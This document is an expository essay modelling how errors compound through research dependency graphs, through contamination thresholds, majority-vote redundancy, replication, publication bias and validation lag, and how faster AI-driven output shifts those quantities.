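# Models of How Errors Compound in Research That Builds on Itself, and What Faster Output Changes

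## What a research dependency graph is and what contamination means

Research results depend on earlier results. A proof uses a lemma from an older paper, and a simulation takes its constants from someone else's measurements. If the older result is wrong and nobody has noticed, the newer one can be wrong too, even if the researchers made no mistakes of their own. Mathematical models treat a body of research as a dependency graph, a network whose nodes are results and whose arrows run from each result to the later results that use it. New work can only build on what already exists, so the arrows never form a loop, but they are hard to trace. Researchers use the models to estimate what share of results ends up wrong, given how often people make new mistakes and how long the mistakes stay hidden. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) proposed one such model in *Is This Correct?* and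 remarked that studies of error in science had mostly ignored research that is wrong because earlier research was wrong.

### Ten results, one of them wrong

Take ten results, numbered in the order in which they appear. Result 2 contains a mistake. Everybody else did their own part correctly.

| Result | Needs | Also cites | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing earlier | | stands |
| 2 | nothing earlier | | wrong by its own error |
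| 3 | 1 and 2 | | fails |
| 4 | 1 | | stands |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | stands |
| 6 | 3 | | fails |
| 7 | either 2 or 4 | | stands, through 4 |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | | fails |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | stands |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | stands |

Results 6 and 8 fail although neither cites result 2. Result 8 also rests on result 4, which is sound, but it needs both supports. Result 7 still holds because it has two separate arguments and only one of them fails. Results 5, 9 and 10 cite failed work as background, so they lose only a reference.

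So four of the ten results are contaminated, meaning each has an error of its own or inherits one. Someone who followed every reference instead would count seven of the eight later results as downstream of result 2, and would overestimate the damage by more than a factor of two.

Quantum information theory has a real graph of this kind. In 2010 Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a theorem about how reliably measurements can tell one quantum state from a set of alternatives. Berta, Brandão, Plenio and colleagues (2022) showed in *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* that the proof does not work, and they examined which other results depended on the lemma. A framework on the lossless conversion of entanglement and other quantum resources used it directly, so the framework's main results no longer counted as proven.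 A theorem about a measure called squashed entanglement also used the lemma but could still be proved with a modified argument. Other results that seemed to depend on the lemma had never needed it.

The lemma turned out to be true. The gap led researchers to look for a new proof, and *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) puts one of the new proofs into Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step, with a short list of standard facts still assumed. A contaminated result has therefore lost support but may still be true. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a similar case in work by AI agents. The agents had reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, then found that their checker had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, but nobody showed any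 of the 269 to be false. The models are cruder than this. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) labels every descendant of a wrong derivation as false, so a contaminated share calculated this way probably overstates the share of false statements.

### Citation and essential dependence

An essential dependence is a use of an earlier result that makes the later result wrong if the earlier one is wrong. Most citations only give background, credit a method or point to a disagreement.

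The difference matters because databases record citations. van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, traced every chain of citations leading back to a 2012 *Nature* paper on cell death, which the journal retracted in 2014 after other groups could not reproduce it. By March 2015 the network held 1,626 articles, but only 57 of them cited the paper directly. Nearly all of the 57 repeated its finding with no indication that it had been retracted. Half were reviews, and the original studies mostly cited it in an introduction or a discussion. Ten of the indirect citers dealt with the same subject, and none carried any trace of the retracted finding. However, the search for indirect damage used keywords, so it could miss a paper that relied on the finding but described it in other terms. van der Vet and Nijveen also left open whether the retraction undermined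 any original study's conclusions.

*Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with harm that grows with citation distance from a retracted paper, up to six steps. But those steps are also citations, and a chain of six may contain no essential dependence. Reading how the citing paper uses the retracted one is a more direct approach. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tried this for citations made at least a year after retraction. Of 24 confirmed cases, 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The reading failed its own quality control, so these cases can't be used to estimate a rate, but they do show that some late citations rely on retracted results.

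Better numbers would require better records of how claims relate to each other. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) points out that software engineering papers show whether one claim depends on or contradicts another only through phrases such as "building on". Some AI systems already record these dependencies. In *EULER* (2026), a multi-agent system for mathematics, withdrawing a claim also withdraws the conclusions that use it, while unrelated parallel routes remain valid. The table treats result 7 the same way.

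### How errors come to light

Validation on release means checking a result when it comes out, for example through peer review or a proof assistant. It can stop an error before anyone builds on it. Even the strictest form, a computer-checked proof, establishes only the formal statement, so someone must still judge whether that statement matches what the paper claims.

All later validation is indirect: a replication fails, a prediction turns out wrong, or an error turns up in later work. The gap in the Stein proof was found through later work. A 2021 preprint applied the 2010 methods to a related problem, a reader found a mistake in the preprint, and the mistake led back to the original proof. The findings from indirect checks also tend to get lost. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one researcher checks a paper's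 key lemma, another runs its code, and a reading group finds an unfair comparison, but their findings are scattered across private notes and social media.

Frequent citation is no substitute for testing a result. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, states that "citation does not constitute replication". A later use tests a result only if that use would visibly fail were the result wrong. Result 9 cites result 3 but would never reveal a problem in it.

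### The quantities

Six quantities describe how contamination spreads. The last column gives their values for the ten-result graph, using invented timings of one new result a month and three months before an error becomes known.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε, own error rate | chance that a new result has a mistake of its own, whatever it rests on | 1 in 10 |
| κ, dependence number | average number of essential dependences that a new result has | 9 over 10 results, or 0.9 |
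| L, validation lag | time from a result's release until someone exposes an error in it and others stop using it | 3 months |
| c, coverage | share of contaminated results that anyone ever exposes | 2 in 4, if only results 2 and 3 come to light |
| F, unvalidated share | share of essential dependences that point to results younger than L | 3 in 9 |
| R, spread number | average number of later results that one contaminated result contaminates directly before its exposure | 3 over 4 results, or 0.75, if nobody finds the error in time |

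Result 7 adds nothing to κ because it still holds if only one of its two supports fails. Once result 2 fails, result 7 cannot hold without result 4.

One result comes out each month, and somebody exposes the error in result 2 in month 5. If readers also trace the damage to result 3 and drop it, results 6 and 8 are not built on it, and only results 2 and 3 are contaminated. R is then an average of 0.5, because result 2 contaminated one successor and result 3 contaminated none.

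If a result instead appears every three days and the lag stays at three months, all ten results exist within a month. All nine essential dependences then point to results that nobody has had time to validate, so F is 1, and all four results are damaged before the error is discovered. This happens even though no one has become more careless and ε and κ are unchanged.

### Four meanings of "running away"

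People who worry that errors in research could run away have at least four different things in mind.

One meaning of "runaway" is that the contaminated share of new results jumps to a high level and stays there however small ε is. From here on, "runaway" used alone has this meaning.

The effects of a single error may also never die out. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call this the survival of error effects. In their model of growing knowledge, it means there is a positive probability that some error's descendants will always include at least one result that still passes as true.

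A queue of claims waiting to be checked can also grow without limit. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the number of claims arriving per unit of time, multiplied by the effort needed to get decisive evidence for one claim and divided by the community's capacity to process such evidence. When the pressure exceeds one, the community can check only some of the claims.

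Finally, each generation of findings may be less reliable than the last. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries about systematic errors compounding in closed loops, where flawed results are used to train the systems that do the next round of research. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) describe a similar feedback loop in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, though they say their list of risks is deliberately exaggerated.

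These have different thresholds. The queue grows when arrivals exceed capacity. In the model of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, whether an error's descendants survive depends on how often and how deeply people check earlier work. A runaway share depends on how many unvalidated results a new result needs. Reliability declines across generations when each round loses more of it than correction restores.

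These problems can also occur separately. An error's descendants can survive forever while their share of a growing literature shrinks toward zero, which is why Ben-Eliezer and colleagues define survival and a low share of undetected false results as distinct properties. However, Brandenberger and colleagues prove that in their models, if every error's line of descendants eventually dies out, the share of undetected false results is small at all times. A queue of unchecked results can grow forever without contaminating anything if nobody builds on those results. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) similarly argues that an unchecked idea becomes a liability only once a later claim or decision relies on it. A field with no backlog can still have a high contaminated share if its reviewers keep missing the same flaw. Degraded training data could also raise ε from one generation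 to the next even if no result essentially depended on another.

### What changes when output gets faster

Speed matters in practice because AI agents can produce research faster than people can review it. In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira released work in theoretical science that swarms of AI agents had produced for them in a few weeks, largely unsupervised. They estimated that one person would need more than seven months to review it. They had found no major error in the part they had checked, but other people or agents can build on the rest before anyone reviews it.

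Suppose AI shortens the time it takes to produce and reuse results but not the time it takes to validate them. In the ten-result graph, this raised F and R. L stayed at three months but spanned many more rounds of research. Speed alone is no reason to expect ε, κ or c to change, although a switch from human to AI authors might change any of them for other reasons.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, raises the objection to this supposition that agents able to do research should also make validation easier, since validation takes reasoning too. DeBardeleben answers that a limit remains wherever a check needs something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experience fits the objection, at least for theoretical work, where agents had found every known error in their output before a person looked at it.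 So the gap between the speeds of production and checking is likely to be wider in laboratory science than in mathematics. The harm comes from this gap, because if the lag in the fast version of the ten-result graph shrank from three months to nine days, F would return to one third, and contamination would again stop at two results.

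## How errors pass from earlier results to a new one

The simplest dependency graph is a chain in which each result needs the one before it and nothing else. The last result stands only if nobody made a mistake anywhere along the way. If the own error rate is ε at every step, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then all n steps are sound with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance that the nth result is contaminated is therefore

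1 − (1 − ε)^n

With ε at 2%, this is 18% at depth 10 and 64% at depth 50. More careful work that lowers ε to 1% only delays the problem, since the chain reaches about the same 64% at depth 100. The 2% is invented, as are the values of ε and κ in the calculations below, except those from a named source.

Most research branches rather than forming a single chain. Some results depend on no earlier results and others depend on several at once, so a better calculation has to allow for this.

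### Results that need every input

Suppose nobody checks results after release. A new result is sound if its authors made no mistake, which has probability 1 − ε, and every earlier result it needs is sound. Let x be the contaminated share of earlier results. If the new result needs k of them, and their soundness is independent, all k are sound with probability (1 − x)^k.

The number k differs from one result to the next. A common choice for counts like this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen when many are possible and each is unlikely. Averaging (1 − x)^k over a Poisson distribution with mean κ gives exp(−κx), so a share (1 − ε)·exp(−κx) of new results is sound. Once the literature is deep enough that new results are contaminated as often as old ones, the same x appears on both sides:

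x = 1 − (1 − ε)·exp(−κx)

With ε set to zero, this is the textbook equation for the size of the largest connected cluster in a random network. Applied to research, it is a rough calculation that uses no data from real fields. The table gives the x that solves the equation.

| Own error rate ε | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 22% | 44% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 35% | 80% |
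| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 32% | 80% |

Below κ = 1, cutting ε cuts contamination almost in proportion. A result has κ essential inputs on average, those inputs have κ² inputs in total, and so on. The sum 1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ) is the average number of places where a mistake could have entered, counting the result itself, so x is about ε/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.5 a result has one ancestor on average, and ε = 5% should give about 10%. The full equation gives 9%, because the approximation counts a result twice when it has two mistakes behind it.

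Above κ = 1, in the runaway regime, the series has no finite sum. A result's ancestry, traced backwards, either runs out after a few steps or keeps widening. An ancestry that keeps widening almost certainly contains a mistake, however careful everyone was. So x is roughly the share of results with an endless ancestry, which is about 80% at κ = 2, and it hardly depends on ε.

The change at κ = 1 is less abrupt than "runaway" suggests, though. At κ = 1.05, only about 9% of results stay contaminated as ε approaches zero. A careful field slightly above the threshold can therefore have a smaller share of contaminated results than a careless one below it, such as the field in the table with κ = 0.9 and ε = 5%.

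How far should anyone trust this equation? Its three main assumptions fail in different ways.

The height of the plateau depends on the Poisson assumption. With a mean of 2, about 14% of results need no earlier ones, which keeps x well below 100%. If every result needed exactly two earlier ones, x would climb to 100% for any ε above zero, as it does in the chain, where each result needs exactly one. The threshold at κ = 1 also holds for other distributions, as long as some results need no earlier ones.

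The equation assumes that inputs are independent, which probably makes it overestimate how many results are affected by errors. In the ten-result graph, result 8 needs results 3 and 4, which both need result 1. A mistake in result 1 would spoil both inputs, but result 8 can fail only once. When inputs depend on the same earlier result, their errors overlap more, so fewer later results are affected than if the inputs were independent.

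Finally, the equation describes a literature with many generations of earlier results. Suppose each generation draws only on the one before it, with ε = 1% and κ = 2. The contaminated share is then 1% in the first generation, followed by 3%, 7%, 13% and 24%, and it does not pass half until the seventh. A young field could therefore be far above the threshold and still look mostly sound. The equation also leaves out cases where people find an error and stop using the result in time, which reduce the number of dependences that pass errors on.

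### Results with more than one support

Now give every result exactly two inputs, but let it stand if either of them is sound, as result 7 does in the ten-result graph. It then fails only through its own error or when both supports fail, so

x = ε + (1 − ε)·x²

If each result needs only one of its two inputs to be right and the literature starts out sound, the contaminated share x settles at ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 1% that is 1.01%, so errors barely accumulate. If each result needs both inputs, contamination reaches 100%. The citation graph is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them without the logic of the arguments.

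The case in between, where a result holds if most of its inputs do, has long been studied in the theory of computing. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine made of unreliable parts could compute reliably. The parts are gates, which turn a few binary inputs into one binary output, and each gate gives the wrong output with some small probability ε. Errors should accumulate over a long chain of gates, but brains also have unreliable parts and manage long chains of steps, and von Neumann guessed that machines could too.

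His remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs whatever value appears at least twice. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through the arithmetic. If each copy is wrong with probability p, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The majority gate can fail as well, so its output is wrong with probability

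ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

With ε at 10%, the gate lowers any error rate p between about 15% and 50%, and repeated layers of these gates hold the rate at about 15%. With ε at 1%, the error rate stays at 1.03% however many layers there are, while in a plain chain it would have risen to 39% after fifty steps.

Once ε reaches 1/6, majority gates no longer help. In Sun's proof, the difference between the new error rate and the old one is a cubic in p with a root at p = 1/2. Dividing out that root leaves a quadratic, which has two distinct real roots only if ε is below 1/6. Without those two roots, no value of p improves, and the output drifts towards a coin toss.

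Two mistakes in an argument seldom cancel, whereas a gate that receives a wrong majority and then malfunctions gives the right answer. Removing this cancellation from Sun's formula lowers the threshold from 1/6 to 1/9, and above the threshold the share of wrong results rises to 100% instead of 50%. Majority support is therefore somewhat more fragile in research than in circuits, although a threshold of 11% for the errors each result introduces itself still leaves a lot of room.

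### Limits on what redundancy can do

Von Neumann got his figure of 1/6 from an argument that later authors call heuristic. He rigorously proved only that reliable computation is possible if the error rate is below 0.73%. Others then worked out the exact thresholds for circuits in which each gate's output goes to just one other gate. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, established that the threshold for gates with two inputs is about 8.9%.

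The computer scientists William Evans and Leonard Schulman proved a limit for circuits of any shape. They measured how much information a gate's output carries about one of the circuit's original inputs. A gate that errs with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of that information. If each gate has k inputs, there can be up to k^n paths through n layers, and the extra paths can make up for the loss along each one. But when k(1 − 2ε)² is less than 1, the loss is too large, and no arrangement of gates can compute reliably as the number of inputs grows. Reliable computation therefore requires ε to be below (1 − 1/√k)/2.

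| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold, each output used once | Evans–Schulman limit, any circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |

Even below these limits, a noisy circuit needs more layers than a perfect one to be reliable. For three-input gates that fail 5% of the time, Sun's statement of the bound implies at least 24% more layers when the circuit has many inputs.

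Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, studied networks with random wiring, which look more like a literature than the designed circuits above do. One node at the top holds a bit, either 0 or 1. Each node in every later layer picks d nodes at random from the layer above and receives a copy of each one's bit. Each copy flips with probability δ, and the node keeps the majority value. They asked whether someone who sees only a very deep layer can work out the original bit better than by guessing.

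For d = 3 they can if δ is below 1/6, but above 1/6 they can't unless the layers grow exponentially, even if they know every link in the network. For d = 2 a majority makes no sense, so Makur and colleagues alternated layers of "and" and "or" gates and got a threshold of 8.9%. These are the same thresholds as for the designed circuits, so random wiring in itself doesn't reduce the noise the network can tolerate here. However, the layers must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the depth, or the bit eventually gets lost at any noise level.

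The model in *Broadcasting in random recursive dags* (Briend, Devroye and Lugosi, 2023) resembles a growing literature still more closely. Each new node picks k parents at random from all existing nodes and takes the majority of noisy copies of their bits. The majority bit among all nodes matches the original more often than chance only when the noise is below a threshold, which again depends on k.

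This offers little reassurance about research, because the nodes in all of these models hold copies of one bit, so correct copies can override wrong ones. The inputs to a research result are usually different things, like a lemma, a measured constant and a piece of software, and a sound lemma can't make up for a wrong constant. Such results need every input, so the earlier equation with its threshold at κ = 1 applies to them.

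An engineer can also plan for redundancy in advance, while researchers mostly use the results that exist, and a lemma usually has one proof. If every result needed three versions, the number required would grow quickly, since a tree of three-input gates ten layers deep needs 59,049 inputs at the bottom. The versions would also have to fail independently, which nobody can guarantee for work that shares data or methods. Still, some areas of research do have something like a majority vote in repeated tests of the same hypothesis.

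### Inheritance through statistical tests

In experimental fields, a false finding often causes further errors indirectly. It leads researchers to test hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, and some of the false ones pass. The basic argument goes back to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which showed that the reliability of a finding depends on the study's statistical power, on bias, and on the share of relationships tested in the field that are real.

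Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, extends the argument over generations of research. Let π be the chance that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. Let Λ be the ratio of the test's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate. By Bayes' theorem a positive finding is true with probability

P = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π)

A test that detects 80% of real effects and gives false positives 5% of the time has Λ = 16. For psychology before its recent reforms, Pollanen assumes π = 10%, power of 35% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Then Λ = 7 and P = 44%, and a typical replication study should succeed about 36% of the time. The Open Science Collaboration found the same rate when it repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because π is a plausible guess and Pollanen concedes that other combinations of π and power fit equally well.

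The next generation of researchers tests follow-ups to these findings. Let q be the chance that a follow-up to a true finding is itself true. Pollanen sets the next generation's π to qP, so reliability changes from one generation to the next like this:

next P = qPΛ / (qPΛ + 1 − qP)

When P is small, the denominator is close to 1 and each generation multiplies reliability by about qΛ. If qΛ is at most 1, reliability falls towards zero. If qΛ is above 1, reliability settles at (qΛ − 1)/(q(Λ − 1)) from any nonzero starting value.

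Pollanen's example of collapse is candidate-gene research, in which scientists picked a few plausible genes and tested them for links to a disease or trait. With Λ = 7 and q = 0.1, qΛ is 0.7. Reliability starts at 0.125 and falls to 0.081, 0.054 and 0.037 over the next three generations. False findings outnumber true ones by 7 to 1 at the start and by 26 to 1 at the end.

Pollanen presents the model as stylised and doesn't use it to predict the course of any field. The rate of decline is also sensitive to the value of Λ. Elsewhere in the same paper, Λ for candidate genes is 10, which makes qΛ exactly 1. Reliability then falls much more slowly, from 17% to 15%, 13% and 12%.

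A bigger problem is that setting π to qP means a follow-up to a false finding is never true. This is right if the follow-up is about how a nonexistent effect works, but wrong if the finding only gave a researcher the idea for the follow-up. Suppose a follow-up to a false candidate-gene finding has the same 2% chance of being true that Pollanen gives a fresh guess. With Λ = 7 and q = 0.1 as before, reliability then rises from 12.5% to about 21% and stays there. The collapse therefore depends at least as much on how much follow-ups depend on earlier findings being true as on the quality of the tests.

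Pollanen's example of recovery is the genome-wide association study, which scans the whole genome and requires extremely strong evidence for each link. There Λ is about 16 million, and with q = 0.5 reliability rises to nearly 100%. A less extreme field can also recover. With Λ = 16 and q = 0.3, reliability rises from 12.5% to 38%, then 68%, then 80%, and levels off at 84%.

Larger samples can't always stop a field's reliability from declining. With a false-positive rate of 5%, Λ can't exceed 20 even if the test detects every real effect. So if at most one in twenty follow-ups to a true finding is true, qΛ can't exceed 1, and reliability declines at any sample size. To stop the decline, the field would need a stricter significance threshold, better follow-up ideas or replication.

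### Replication and publication

Replication is powerful in Pollanen's framework because the Λ values of independent tests multiply. If researchers accept a finding only after two independent positive studies, Λ becomes Λ². In the candidate-gene example, this raises Λ from 7 to 49 and qΛ from 0.7 to 4.9. Reliability then rises from 50% and levels off at 81% instead of collapsing. This assumes that the two studies don't share a flaw and that researchers don't hide negative results.

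McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, modeled replication when it isn't required and researchers choose what to study. In each period, a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or repeats a test of a published one chosen at random. Each hypothesis has a tally, which is the number of published positive findings minus published negative ones. The tallies of true hypotheses tend to rise and those of false ones tend to fall, so replication slowly separates them.

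The tally needed before most hypotheses are true varies a lot. In an optimistic scenario, 10% of new hypotheses are true, tests detect 80% of real effects, and false positives occur 5% of the time. Most hypotheses with a tally of 2 are then true, so a single successful replication is enough. In a pessimistic scenario, one new hypothesis in a thousand is true, tests are weaker, and many negative findings go unpublished. The tally must then reach 5 or more. McElreath and Smaldino stress that whatever makes first studies unreliable makes replications unreliable too.

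They also found that the amount of replication has very little effect on how far one can trust a hypothesis with a given tally. More replication mainly helps more hypotheses reach a high tally. So for someone choosing what to build on, a claim's own record matters much more than how often the field replicates.

A false hypothesis can build up a good record if failed tests go unpublished. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how a community comes to accept a claim as fact. In their model, researchers test the claim repeatedly. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones, and readers update their belief correctly except that they don't allow for this bias. When belief gets high enough, the claim counts as fact and testing stops.

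If researchers run 1,000 tests of a false claim, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will come out positive and 950 negative. If journals publish one negative result in twenty, readers see about 50 positives and 48 negatives. Each positive multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, while each negative divides them by only 4.75. Belief in the false claim therefore rises steadily as testing continues.

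Publication bias also has a threshold effect. With a 5% false-positive rate, 60% power and strict standards for acceptance, a false claim will probably become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Bias strong enough to cross that threshold is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite 74 registered antidepressant studies, in which 37 of the 38 positive studies were published as positive but only 3 of the 24 negative ones were published as negative. Below the threshold, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because the published evidence favors the false claim on average. False claims are also more likely to be accepted if the real false-positive rate is higher than the stated one. If the real rate is 25% and the stated rate is 5%, some false claims become accepted even when journals publish every result.

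McElreath and Smaldino are less worried about publication bias. In their model, leaving negative findings about new hypotheses unpublished does little harm and often helps, because it keeps researchers from wasting replications on ideas that have already failed. Nissen and colleagues doubt this and attribute most of the benefit to the model's use of tallies, which record only the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. Suppose false positives are rare and tests often miss real effects. Then one negative result and no positives is mild evidence against a claim, while three positives and four negatives is strong evidence for it, yet both have a tally of −1. Missing data can therefore help readers who see only the tally, but not readers who see both counts.

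The objection seems right about the tally, but it doesn't refute the argument about wasted effort. Both models favour publishing negative results on claims that people already believe. McElreath and Smaldino found that a failed replication is usually more informative than a successful one. Nissen and colleagues found that false facts become much rarer if negative results get easier to publish as belief in a claim grows.

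Both models treat each claim as independent of the others, so neither has a dependency graph. They describe how a false result comes to be accepted, which makes them mainly relevant to ε. Nissen and colleagues mention that real claims are interconnected, so a false claim accepted as fact eventually conflicts with others and people have to re-examine it.

### Where speed comes in

The models above count steps, generations or tests, not time. If AI agents went through generations of research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a field would reach the same contaminated share, or the same reliability, ten times sooner. A recovering field would also recover ten times sooner. Speed changes where a field ends up only if it changes another quantity in the models.

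One possibility is that test quality falls, because an agent that can run an analysis in seconds can also run many and report only the one that worked. Pollanen gives a formula for the case where the analyses are independent and failures are never reported. Reliability in the recovering field with Λ = 16 and q = 0.3 levelled off at 84%. If researchers in that field try up to five analyses per hypothesis, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 23% and Λ drops to 4.4, so reliability levels off at 32%. With up to ten analyses, qΛ is 0.75 and the field collapses. Different analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so each extra analysis probably does less damage than the formula predicts.

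Faster output could also shift effort from replication to new hypotheses, if new hypotheses are easier to produce. By McElreath and Smaldino's account, a claim with three successful replications would be about as trustworthy as before, but fewer claims would be replicated that often. More of the results available to build on would have been tested only once.

The odds that a follow-up hypothesis is true could also fall. In a separate model by Pollanen that includes time, π declines every year because researchers use up the good hypotheses and competition pushes them towards speculative ones. In his example, 70% of hypotheses are true at the start, and this share shrinks by about 5% a year. With 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%, the field can keep its findings 95% reliable for about five years. If AI made the decline ten times as fast, which is an assumption no one has tested by measurement,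 that period would shrink to about six months. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% would then extend it to nearly four years.

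## How far an error spreads before it is found

The contamination equation with its threshold at κ = 1 assumes that nobody checks a result after its release. But often somebody eventually finds the error, and other researchers then stop building on the result. The damage depends on how much they have already built on it.

Mathematicians model this with a branching process, which they also use for the survival of family names and the early stage of an epidemic. Each contaminated result directly contaminates some number of later results, and each of those does the same. The average number is the spread number R. One error leads to R contaminated results at the first step, R² at the second, and so on. If R is below 1 the cascade dies out, and its average total size, counting the original error, is

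1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 contaminated results at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. In the ten-result graph, R was 0.75 when nobody found the error in time, and four results were contaminated, which matches the formula. If R is above 1, the cascade may continue forever, but it can also die out by chance. With R = 1.2 and a Poisson number of direct descendants, it dies out 69% of the time.

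Cascades vary widely in size around the average. *A mathematical theory of citing*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, uses a branching process to model citations that authors copy from one reference list to the next. Its formula for the total number of citations works equally well for errors. The chance that a cascade ends with exactly n members is (nR)^(n−1)·e^(−nR)/n!. At R = 0.9, about 41% of errors contaminate nothing else. Fewer than 2% of cascades reach 100 results, but those cascades contain about a third of all contaminated results. Someone who investigates a handful of errors will therefore probably find little harm, even in a field where errors do a lot of harm overall.

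Misprints in citations are a minor example of errors that spread by copying. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints in citations to twelve well-known papers and found that many were identical. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. A wrong page number doesn't damage an argument, but it can spread this way only if people reuse earlier work without checking it.

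### Counting what people build during the lag

The spread number depends on how quickly people reuse results and how quickly the literature grows. Suppose the number of new results per year grows at rate g, so that output at time t is proportional to e^(gt). Let a(τ) be the age distribution of essential dependences, so a share a(τ)·dτ of them point to results between τ and τ + dτ years old. For simplicity, suppose also that people find every error exactly L years after the result's release and immediately stop using the result.

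When a wrong result is τ years old, new results are appearing e^(gτ) times as fast as when it came out. Each new result has on average κ·a(τ)·dτ essential dependences on results of about that age. The wrong result therefore picks up new dependents at a rate of κ·a(τ)·e^(gτ) a year. Adding these up over the lag gives

R = κ·∫₀ᴸ a(τ)·e^(gτ) dτ

One can also start from a new result and look back at its inputs. The share of them that are younger than L is the unvalidated share:

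F = ∫₀ᴸ a(τ) dτ

A new result therefore has κF unvalidated dependences on average. F doesn't depend on the growth rate, because it describes the inputs of a single result. R equals κF if the literature stays the same size, but is larger if the literature is growing, because each year's results then supply inputs to more results the next year.

In a deliberately extreme example, κ = 0.8, L = 2 years, and dependence ages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 years. Output more than triples annually (g = 1.2 a year). Then 39% of dependences are unvalidated, so κF is about 0.31. But R is about 1.2, because output grows elevenfold in the two years before anyone finds the error.

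R is above 1 here and κF is well below 1, so they seem to disagree about whether this field is in trouble. The Euler–Lotka equation resolves this. Demographers use it to calculate how fast a population grows from the ages at which its members have children. Let B(t) be the number of results per year that one error newly contaminates at time t, directly or through a chain. Each of them has a contaminated parent that came out some time τ earlier, so

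B(t) = ∫₀ᴸ B(t − τ)·κ·a(τ)·e^(gτ) dτ

If the descendants grow at a steady rate r, then B(t) is proportional to e^(rt), and the equation becomes

1 = κ·∫₀ᴸ a(τ)·e^((g − r)τ) dτ

The right-hand side falls as r rises. At r = 0 it equals R, so the solution is positive only if R is above 1. At r = g it equals κF, so the descendants outgrow the literature only if κF is above 1.

In the example, r is about 0.14. The error's descendants increase by 15% a year while the literature increases by 232%, so their share of new results shrinks by about two-thirds every year. The rising count of contaminated papers might reasonably worry someone, but a researcher choosing what to build on cares about the share, for which κF is the relevant number.

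Researchers also keep making new mistakes, so the total contaminated share doesn't fall to zero. Since only unvalidated dependences can pass an error on, κF replaces κ in the earlier equation:

x = 1 − (1 − ε)·exp(−κFx)

This assumes that researchers replace a withdrawn result with a sound one. Runaway now requires κF to be above 1, so a field with κ well above 1 can still avoid it if researchers mostly build on older work.

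### Faster research with the same lag

If everything happens s times as fast, people build on results in 1/s of the time, output grows at rate sg, and errors are found after L/s. The new age distribution is s·a(sτ), and substituting u = sτ in the two integrals gives exactly the old values of R and F. Speeding up research and validation equally therefore does not change the contaminated share. The field produces more wrong results per year only because it produces more results.

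If AI makes reuse ten times as fast but the lag stays at two years, the average age of a dependence drops from 4 years to about 5 months, and F rises from 39% to 99%. The table shows the contaminated share before and after. The values of κ, ε and L are again invented to illustrate the equation.

| κ | Own error rate ε | κF before and after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% | 0.31, 0.79 | 3% | 8% |
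| 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.31, 0.79 | 0.15% | 0.48% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 0.59, 1.49 | 5% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.24% | 58% |

When κ = 0.8, the speed-up roughly triples contamination, but further acceleration would add little. F can never exceed 1, so with ε at 2%, even infinitely fast reuse would raise the contaminated share only from 8.1% to 8.3%. When κ = 1.5, the speed-up pushes the field past the threshold, and making twenty times fewer mistakes barely reduces contamination.

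Before the speed-up, the two fields have similar contaminated shares, 3% and 5%. Nobody could tell from their error rates alone which field's share would later climb. With κ = 1.5 and ε = 2%, the share takes about eight rounds of research, or roughly three years at the new speed, to pass one half.

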